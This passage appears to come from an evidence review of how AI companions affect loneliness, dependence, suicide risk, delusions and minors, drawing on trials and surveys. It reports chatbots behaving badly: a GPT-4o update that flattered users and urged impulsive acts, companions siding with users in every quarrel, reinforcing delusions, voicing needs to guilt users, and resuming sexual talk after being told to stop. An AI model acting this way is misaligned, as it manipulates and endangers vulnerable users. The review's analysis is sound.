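*Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026) combined 18 interviews with a quasi-experiment, which used social media posts to estimate the effect of AI companions without assigning people at random. The results were mixed. Users expressed more grief and focused more on other people, but they also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Hidden differences between the people being compared can still distort this kind of estimate. For example, some people may download a companion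 because their depression has started to get worse.

### A companion against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or, as a control group, playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and checked daily screenshots to make sure participants did the task. They did it on 6.6 days a week on average, and 155 finished the study.

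The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships. After a week, the Replika group reported more desire to connect, scoring 1.95 on a five-point scale against 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks and gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as the Replika group wanting more to connect with other people. However, the questions asked whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so a high score could also mean that they felt something was missing.

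With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). That is a fairly large effect for ten minutes a day, and the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. It therefore gives some evidence against a large average harm or benefit over three weeks.

The researchers also tested whether Replika was habit-forming by asking participants, four weeks after the trial ended, whether they had kept using it or playing the word games. In each group, 65 people replied. Forty had kept playing word games (62%), but only 14 had kept talking to Replika (22%). Six of those 14 were still using it at the time of the survey, compared with 26 of the 40 players. So Replika was less habit-forming than the word games for people who were paid to take part and hadn't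 gone looking for a companion. We can't infer much from this about people who install Replika because they have nobody else to talk to.

Two earlier studies that Guingrich and Graziano summarise also give little sign of rapid dependence. In the first, researchers encouraged 89 people to use chatbots for social and emotional conversations for ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. The chatbot group became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and came to like spending time with other people more. In the second, 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, an older chatbot. They liked it less and told it less as time went on.

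### Warm models, cold models and personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run much larger trials. The first, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship with users affects them differently from one that avoids it. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait. Adding the pattern to Llama 3.1, an openly available model, made it warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. A group of 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

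In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, was about 6 points higher with warm models. It grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People who had used warm models were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

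None of this improved their health. Emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general well-being, was the same after a month with a warm model as with a cold one. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. For loneliness and social connection, it ran from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. Unlike the Replika trial, this one was large enough to rule out all but a very small average difference. But it compared only warm and cold chatbots, so it can't show whether people would have been better off with neither.

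Averages might hide a minority who were developing a problem, so Kirk and colleagues also examined individual trends. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also about emotional topics. These figures are a reason to keep monitoring, but they don't measure how many people were harmed, because "wanting" here means sadness when conversations ended, and a person could fit the pattern while sleeping, working and seeing friends as before.

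The Institute's other trial tested a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

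Following the advice did not give people who had discussed a problem an advantage over those who had talked about hobbies. Right after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on the trial's combined well-being score. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who followed advice did improve more than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may simply have been readier to change something in their lives.

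The trial also shows why comparison groups matter. By the follow-up, about 6 to 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. The rate was about the same among people who had taken advice from AI and people who had talked about hobbies. Without the hobby group, readers could have blamed the advice for the worsening.

Trials of this size are poor at detecting rare but serious harms. If none of the 2,302 participants suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be about 1 in 770, or 130,000 people among 100 million users. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out harmful replies before participants could see them. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful message. The results therefore offer little reassurance about the risks to suicidal or delusional users, which have to be studied with other kinds of evidence.

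### Confiding in a companion

Companions look worse in studies of people who chose to use them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026. The participants who said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, about 12% of the sample, reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among people who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot. Stanford University (2026) calls this especially striking because opening up usually has the opposite effect in human relationships.

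More intensive use overall went with higher well-being, partly because of how the researchers measured intensity. They adapted their scale from a questionnaire about Facebook, and it doesn't simply count hours. According to Stanford University's account, people who used the chatbots intensely and felt proud of it or found it meaningful tended to score well. While 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, 51% described theirs with words such as "friend" or "partner", so the figure of −0.48 applies to a much smaller group than everyone who feels some bond.

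The headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), is too strong because the survey measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time and so can't show that anything got worse. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and disclosed more to them. Low well-being could also lead to chatbot use, since a person whose life is going badly has more to confide and may have fewer people to confide in.

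Trials that randomly assigned conversation topics can help here, because some people were assigned to talk about personal matters whether or not they felt the need. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (0.03), but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). In Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold models, people's emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after a month of emotional conversations than after a month of conversations about politics. Luettgau and colleagues' participants felt worse after discussing a problem, but only briefly.

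All of these effects on well-being are negative, so confiding in a chatbot may do some harm. But they are far smaller than the gap in the survey. If confiding did that much harm, a month of assigned confiding should have had a larger effect. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between people who confide in companions and people who don't. The trials can't confirm this, though, because someone paid to answer a daily prompt is unlikely to reveal as much as someone who talks about her marriage with a chatbot she has used for two years.

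### Following people for a year

Longer studies can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice about life decisions.

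People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later. We would expect this if loneliness leads people to use chatbots and chatbots then make the loneliness worse.

The evidence for the second half of that loop is weaker than for the first. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict a later loss of connection. The researchers asked about breakups, moves and new relationships to account for some outside causes, but they could not have asked about everything that might make a person both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot, such as a friend slowly losing interest. They call the analysis exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

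Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for an average of 12 months. Those who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and became more likely to use them for companionship and to tell them personal things. But early use did not directly predict later well-being. The link described in the paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, is indirect.

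At the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.15 more well-being. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.15 gives a tiny indirect association of about −0.02. The researchers measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so reverse causation could also explain the association. As with B, depression might have come first and changed all three. The result fits displacement, the idea that chatbot use takes the place of human company, but doesn't demonstrate it.

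The study also lost most of its participants. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. Most of the original participants had left the recruitment site. People with higher well-being and people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return, so the study lost many heavy users who had been doing well. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but no correction can show what happened to the people who didn't return.

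### Why therapeutic chatbots are a separate case

The most encouraging results come from therapeutic chatbots. The best-known is Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In its trial, adults with conditions such as generalised anxiety disorder either got four weeks of access or were put on a waiting list. Vannoy and colleagues report that symptoms fell significantly and that the improvement persisted at eight weeks.

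In another trial, 2,936 Americans had a structured conversation with either a neutral chatbot or one of four well-being chatbots, which covered themes such as gratitude or meaning. All four well-being chatbots improved mood and life satisfaction in the short term and reduced anxiety. Most also made people more motivated to see a human therapist.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app that looks more like a companion. Students at several American institutions used the app, Flourish, for six weeks. Its chatbot, Sunnie, holds brief conversations and then suggests exercises based on research into well-being. De Freitas reports that students who received such an app had better well-being, were less lonely, and felt more connected to their university than students who did not receive one.

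Li and colleagues reviewed the evidence for each kind of system and graded its strength. The best-supported benefit was short-term symptom relief from therapeutic chatbots in some settings, for which the evidence included meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. They described the evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness in the long term as still emerging, and they distinguished the two claims so that readers would not treat evidence for one as proof of the other.

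The results don't transfer partly because the exercise may matter more than the conversation. Vannoy and colleagues describe a comparison of gratitude and self-affirmation exercises done with and without a chatbot. People's moods were similar either way. The comparison had no neutral group, so perhaps neither version helped. But if the benefit comes from the exercise, a companion that just chats about your day leaves out the useful part.

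What people discuss with an AI can also increase or reduce their contact with others. In another experiment that Vannoy and colleagues cite, students who talked to an AI system about good social interactions had more contact with people the next day than students who talked to it about breathing exercises. An open-ended companion could have the same conversation, but nothing ensures that it will.

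Treatment trials are also designed to answer an easier question. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so any attention might make the treated group feel better by comparison. And a drop in anxiety symptoms after eight weeks is weak evidence about whether someone will still see friends after two years with a companion that has no final session. Likewise, a study showing harm from companions would not be a reason to withdraw a chatbot that treats panic attacks.

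### Is there a safe number of minutes?

These studies don't give parents or regulators a basis for setting a daily limit, such as 30 minutes, because none of them randomly assigned people to different amounts of daily use.

| Study | Time with the chatbot | Who chose the amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Average of 5.3 minutes a day for 28 days | Participants, above a requested 5 minutes | Other voices and topics |
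| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Researchers set the minimum | Word games |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Researchers | Colder models |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation of 20 minutes | Researchers | Talk about hobbies |
| Folk and Dunn | Frequency over four months, surveyed for a year | Participants | None assigned |
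| Zhang and colleagues | Intensity scale, surveyed twice in a year | Participants | None assigned |

Kirk and colleagues report a dose-response curve in which the dose is how strongly the model seeks a relationship. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and fell at the warmest. This result might help designers decide how warm to make a chatbot, but it can't help parents set time limits.

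Fang and colleagues came closest to showing how outcomes change with daily minutes of use, but they summarised the relationship with straight lines, which cannot show a point where harm begins. No participant averaged more than 28 minutes a day, so extending those lines to B's three hours would be guesswork, even if the time spent had caused the loneliness.

At most, the trials support the conclusion that five to ten minutes of use a day for three or four weeks is unlikely to change the average adult's loneliness or well-being much in either direction. They don't establish ten minutes as a safe limit, because a user could receive dangerous advice in that time, and an hour may be harmless for somebody who would otherwise have watched television. The trials in the table also recruited adults, so they can't be used to set a limit for children. A legislature could still set a time limit as a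 precaution, but it would have to choose the number on other grounds.

Operators could run a more useful trial by testing reduced use, since it would be unethical to make isolated people talk to a companion for three hours a day. Many heavy users already talk to one that much, and some want to cut down. An operator could offer those users a daily cap and randomly assign them to get it now or in three months. Independent researchers could then ask both groups how lonely they felt and how often they had seen other people. This would add a comparison group to the trial reduction suggested for B.

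## Who is at greatest risk

Small average effects can hide severe harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots could not rule out an average harm of 0.05 standard deviations. Suppose the warm chatbots had severely harmed one user in 100, by three standard deviations, and had not affected the other 99. The average would have fallen by only 0.03 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed the harm. The same rate among 100 million users would mean severe harm to a million people. An average can hide a large benefit to a few people in the same way.

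Researchers worry most about people with suicidal thoughts, people prone to delusions or mania, minors, and people with little human contact. These groups can overlap, as in the case of an isolated 15-year-old with suicidal thoughts.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny share is a lot of people.

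| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

We can't add the rows together, because some users show more than one sign. We also can't multiply by 52 to get a yearly total, because the same person may show signs in more than one week.

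The estimates are also rough. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who were not suicidal and OpenAI did not correct for this, those errors would make up 0.05% of users, a third of the published figure. The company warned that its estimates could change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, still cited the October 2025 figures and noted that nobody had independently verified them.

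Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people go through a four-week period of suicidal planning each year. About 0.15% would be in one at any moment (2% × 4/52). If they all mentioned it to a chatbot that had no effect on them, its operator would report the same share as OpenAI did. The count would also include anyone the chatbot had talked out of suicide, and would miss anyone it had harmed who never mentioned suicide.

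Attachment to ChatGPT is different because it can't exist without ChatGPT. The open question is whether it leaves the person worse off. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to the meaning of overreliance. But it may not be clear from a transcript whether a user's friendships ended before or after the attachment began.

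### People with suicidal thoughts

A chatbot could make a suicidal person worse in at least two ways. First, it could agree with them. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them needs a reply that questions this, but a model that has learned to agree may offer a sympathetic version of the same thought. Second, it could take the place of a person who would have acted. Someone who vents to a chatbot because it won't raise the alarm may find relief, but a worried friend might have come over to check on them.

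The most serious evidence comes from deaths. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after what SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes as an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, has since spoken publicly about the risks, and several bereaved families have sued chatbot companies. Cases like this can show what a chatbot wrote to a vulnerable person, which can be enough to condemn the reply, but they don't show how often such deaths occur or whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. Publicity is also selective, because a death may lead to a lawsuit and months of news coverage, while probably nobody else hears about it when a chatbot persuades someone to put off a suicide attempt.

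Researchers have also tested chatbots with written scenarios. The scoping review concludes that chatbots respond inappropriately to mental health queries by clinical standards. OpenAI's own tests suggest that this depends heavily on the model. Clinicians compared answers to 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But clinicians rating the same responses to sensitive conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so they disagree about whether some of the answers were failures. These tests also don't measure whether anyone was harmed or helped.

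The best-known evidence of benefit is a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which Maples, Cerit and colleagues published in 2024 as *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. Thirty of the students, about 3%, reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them were right, the app may have saved lives, and anyone who proposes taking it away has to take that into account.

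But self-reports without a control group are weak evidence. Suicidal thoughts come and go, and people are most likely to seek help at their worst moment, so many would have felt better some days later whatever they had turned to. A student who talked to Replika at that moment will naturally credit it for the improvement. The survey also reached only people who were using the app and able to answer, so it could not include anyone who had died and would tend to miss students who had found Replika upsetting and deleted it.

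The 3% is also a share of all the students surveyed, not of those who had been suicidal. The 30 students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts would be half of the suicidal group if it numbered 60, but only a tenth if it numbered 300. The study had no comparison group of similar students without the app, so it can't show how many would have stopped having suicidal thoughts anyway. The app was also built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the result is a poor guide to current companions, which could do better or worse.

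The survey does justify a proper trial, with human clinicians on call. It doesn't justify advertising a companion app as suicide prevention.

### People prone to delusions or mania

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality and can accompany mania. Journalists and some researchers use "AI psychosis" for cases in which such symptoms appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) calls this a working construct, not a validated clinical entity.

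*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use interact with two weaknesses of chatbots, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up.

A man whose brother has bipolar disorder has been sleeping four hours a night. He keeps seeing the number 417 on licence plates and asks a chatbot whether it could mean something. The chatbot calls this a fascinating question and lists what 417 has meant in various traditions, making some of it up. The man takes the list as outside confirmation, although the chatbot was only elaborating on his own suggestion.

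A man believes someone is sending him numbers, and a chatbot has encouraged the belief. The next night he asks it who the sender is. A language model writes what plausibly follows from the conversation so far, and naming a possible sender fits this conversation better than questioning whether there is one. If the product has memory, it can carry the belief into the next session as a fact about him.

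By the second week he is chatting until four in the morning, and the lack of sleep is making his mania worse. He has skipped dinner with the friends who would have laughed at the licence plates. When his sister tells him to see a doctor, he pastes her message into the chat and says she has never understood him. The chatbot has only his side of the story, and it helps him interpret her concern as fear of his discovery. He now sees the people who might have corrected him mainly through the chatbot's interpretations.

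Tong and colleagues call this kind of process a delusional feedback loop. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) adds that a chatbot may validate persecutory beliefs as well as grandiose ones, so the man could equally have become convinced that the senders were hunting him. Often no single reply marks the point where things went wrong. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users drifting over days or weeks, even when nobody has written anything overtly unsafe. In some of these cases, compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people come first, and a relative would probably notice the lost sleep before the strange belief.

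Clinical reports fit this account. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The report is unusually informative because it includes excerpts from his conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. As the title indicates, drugs induced the mania, but the chatbot may have made the episode worse or harder to treat.

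Most of the other evidence is weaker. Tong and colleagues drew partly on media accounts and court documents. Only seven of the 119 articles in the scoping review dealt with AI psychosis, and the reviewers described the topic as heavily conceptual. In an experiment that Bockting and colleagues cite, sycophantic replies made users more confident in their own beliefs. This supports one step in the causal argument but is far from showing that such replies can make a healthy person psychotic.

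The main difficulty is establishing whether heavy chatbot use came before a manic episode or resulted from it. People who are becoming manic tend to sleep less and talk more, so a transcript of hundreds of pages may be a symptom of the episode. Researchers would learn more by comparing dated chat logs with sleep and medical records, which could show whether the chatbot agreed with a delusional belief before or after it became fixed.

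Researchers could also compare model versions to test whether sycophantic replies cause many psychotic episodes. On OpenAI's automated evaluation of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, an earlier GPT-5 met the company's standards 27% of the time and the October 2025 version 92%. If sycophantic replies cause many episodes, hospitals should have seen fewer cases among people using the newer version. Nobody outside the company can easily check this unless they know which version each patient used.

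There is little evidence that chatbots benefit people with a history of psychosis or mania. In principle, a chatbot that responds calmly at three in the morning could help a frightened person. OpenAI gives an example in which a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and encourages the user to contact someone. The example shows how OpenAI wants its model to answer, but not whether such an answer helps someone who is delusional. Until a trial has tested that, people with this history have good reason to be more cautious than other users, especially when they are sleeping badly.

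### Minors

The developmental argument is that teenagers are still learning skills that an AI companion doesn't require. A 14-year-old who insults a friend has to work out why she is upset and win her back, which isn't necessary with a chatbot. In written answers to US senators, the psychologist Prinstein (2025) raised the concern that "frictionless" relationships with AI could affect how resilience and empathy develop. He presented this as a question for research and proposed, among other studies, comparing how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot, then measuring how well they solve problems and manage their emotions afterwards. In the scoping review, only one of 32 conceptual articles argued that excessive use might impair children's social and emotional development.

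Many children use chatbots before they are 13, the official minimum age for the most popular ones. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds used chatbots. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) describes a RAND survey in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice.

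At the AI Psychological Research Coalition's first conference, held at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in October 2026, Prinstein shared findings from his survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. SmarterArticles reports that more than half were using chatbots, and that roughly two to four children in every classroom (8% to 16% of a class of 25) said they would rather interact with an AI than with a human peer. These children are worth identifying, but a stated preference doesn't show that they have given up friends, and some may prefer a chatbot because their classmates bully them.

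Prinstein also said that children were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". Those reasons might include sexual role-play or a hidden crisis, but a child might also want to ask how to come out to their family as gay, or whether what happens at home is normal. Privacy makes it harder for adults to help, but some children need it because they can't safely confide in the adults around them.

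The conference ended with agreement on seven areas for urgent research: mental illness, cognition, social functioning, emotion regulation and identity, overreliance, how people form beliefs, and child development. These are open questions, and they support alarm less strongly than some speakers implied. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that partnered in the event, declared "a public health emergency". Advocates also helped launch the coalition. Fairplay (2026), which campaigns for laws to protect children from AI, announced in February that it was joining the launch, alongside the Center for Humane Technology.

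The researchers' findings may still be right, and there is a serious case for acting before the evidence is complete. Vivek Murthy, a former US Surgeon General, argued at the conference that research and policy must move faster together to avoid repeating what happened with social media. A study of how AI companions affect adult relationships could take ten years, and today's 12-year-olds will be adults by then. But acting early might take support away from teenagers who have no better source of it, a trade-off that matters especially for bans.

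A Jed Foundation survey (2026) found that students who used AI for emotional support, for companionship or during difficult emotions were lonelier, had poorer mental health and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Some of those suicidal thoughts may have occurred before the students used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use was contributing to poor mental health or whether distressed students were more likely to turn to AI.

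In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the developmental psychologist Anne Maheux describes preliminary data suggesting that children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then add to their difficulties. A 15-year-old in Texas gave NPR a mild example of how that might happen. He was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. One reassuring answer could help him get back to studying, but a chatbot can go on reassuring him all evening, whereas a parent would eventually tire of the question and tell him to open the textbook.

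Most young people don't seem captivated by AI. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey, only 11% of teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without. YouTube was the choice of 32% of teenagers and 66% of younger children. These figures are evidence against widespread compulsion, but they are weak evidence about the few children in each class who prefer AI to their peers. An adult should ask what has gone wrong with those children's peers as well as what the chatbot is doing.

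### People with little human contact

The discomfort of loneliness can push people to phone a cousin or join a choir, and an AI companion that relieves it every evening might remove that push. The opposing argument is that someone with no friends has no friendships for the companion to displace, so talking to it can only help. The two arguments differ partly in the period they consider, since an hour of conversation may help tonight but prevent a friendship the person would have formed next year.

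Folk and Dunn's year-long surveys gave the worry some support when they measured emotional isolation, but not when they measured social connection more broadly. The students who used Replika were lonelier than typical students yet still reported high social support, so people can feel lonely even when they have others to turn to. Loneliness and a lack of company may therefore need different kinds of help, such as help with depression or shyness for someone with a loving family, or a lift into town for someone who sees nobody for a week.

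A user's risk may depend more on what the chatbot replaces than on how isolated the user is. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* found that short-term relief was common among young people who used AI for mental health concerns, but that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was one part of a wider support system. People who can't get care may be more unwell or poorer to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the finding is a reason to ask isolated users whether the chatbot has helped them reach anyone else.

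Isolated people might also gain the most from a therapeutic chatbot, since many of them can't get other treatment. Bockting and colleagues argue that well-designed systems could narrow the gap between how many people need mental health care and how many receive it. But people who use a companion app alone don't get the safety review used in research on generative therapy chatbots, where, as they also point out, clinicians manually checked all the messages.

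Isolated people also have no one around to notice when things start to go wrong. This may be the greatest danger of isolation, because it makes the other risks worse. The man with the licence plates had a sister who told him to see a doctor, and a suicidal student may have a roommate who sees that she has stopped eating. Case A, the invented 61-year-old, lives alone but has two old friends. If they moved away, A's nightly messages might not change, but nobody would be left to notice if A stopped sleeping or began to talk about dying.

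## Which design features push use towards harm

If A's two old friends moved away, A's safety would depend more on how the chatbot behaves. An operator can't control who is isolated, but it decides whether its chatbot agrees with everything A writes, claims to miss A or sends messages at midnight. There is good evidence that some of these features keep people talking, but much less evidence that any one of them leaves people worse off, because researchers have rarely changed a single feature and followed users for months. Even the trials of warm and cold models changed several traits at once.

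### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Agreement is pleasant, especially for someone who is upset. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said that whenever she described a problem with her boyfriend, her companion told her she was right and he was wrong, and it felt good to have someone on her side. Another told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she came to trust its judgement more and ask for it more often.

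Training can make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone intending it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later admitted that the model had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the others it used in training. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the main score, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

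An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A woman asks for help writing a message to cut off her sister. A reply that suggests waiting until morning gets 8 out of 10 on the main score and 4 on user approval. A reply that praises her courage and drafts the message gets 5 on the main score and 9 on approval. If the main score counts for 80% of the total and approval for the rest, the cautious reply scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If each counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6.

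According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after good results from A/B tests, which give a new version to some users and compare their reactions with those of other users. These tests were unlikely to catch the model's excessive agreeableness, because they measured much the same approval that had helped to cause it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had no test aimed at this problem. The company withdrew the update within days. It thought that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may have contributed, along with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

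Newer models do better on some related tests, such as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o on conversations about suicide. But that test didn't measure sycophancy, and a model could handle a crisis well and still take the user's side in every quarrel. An evaluator could test for sycophancy by describing each of several quarrels twice, once as a woman and once as her boyfriend, and counting how often the model sides with whoever is typing.

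### Claims to have feelings or needs

A companion that claims to have a life of its own can offer comfort that a neutral program can't. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one autistic man's companion claimed its family had hated its autism. He said being able to relate to each other helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

The same kind of claim can change what people believe. Another participant asked her companion whether it would look for her if it came into the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded that it probably did love her.

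An AI companion's claims of need are riskier than its claims of affection because they give the user the job of meeting those needs. A student told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he started asking about its worries. Another participant's companion kept asking her whether she really loved it and rejected her answer when she swore that she did.

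De Freitas predicts that such appeals for care will work better on more attached users, and that people who give care to an AI will give less to other people. Both predictions still need testing. He suspects that adolescents, and older people who have lost family or pets, are especially susceptible.

Companion apps often suggest that their characters have feelings. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded scripted sessions on five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and noted each design feature that might manipulate users or encourage a bond. Of their 575 notes, 171 concerned human-like design, most often a suggestion that the character had emotions, desires or other inner states. Characters expressed vulnerability and pining from the start of the conversation, before any relationship could have developed. The counts describe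 what a new user encounters but don't measure its effects.

### Romantic and other roles

A companion's role, such as girlfriend, coach or guardian, can come from the user, the operator or the conversation itself. Chen and Hiniker found that the system sometimes introduced the role first. One woman asked an AI for an essay, and it added a line thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had written, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner.

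Many people want a romantic AI companion, and one man in the study chose an app because it could create explicit images. But another participant told her companion to stop sexualising their conversations, and it apologised, then did it again.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether some AI companion roles go with more signs of behavioural addiction than others. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to find 8,207 user-described interactions with AI companions. The model sorted these into ten roles and looked for six signs of addiction. Friends made up 36% of the interactions, romantic partners 31% and coaches 13%. The rest were guardians, therapists, artists, twins, soulmates, philosophers and caretakers.

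The most common sign in every companion role was using the companion to change one's mood, which appeared in 38% of interactions with companions acting as romantic partners. Strong attachment appeared in 15%. The companion dominated the user's thoughts or routines in 32% of interactions with soulmates and 29% of those with romantic partners. But disruption of daily life, which is closer to what most people mean by harm, was more common with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%).

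These percentages don't measure how many users are addicted. Agarwal and colleagues counted signs generously. For example, they found two signs in the case of a person who sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work. In a small sample checked against human judgements, the model's labels for addiction signs were 80% accurate. The researchers also kept only the more popular posts from the Character.AI community, which probably favours dramatic stories.

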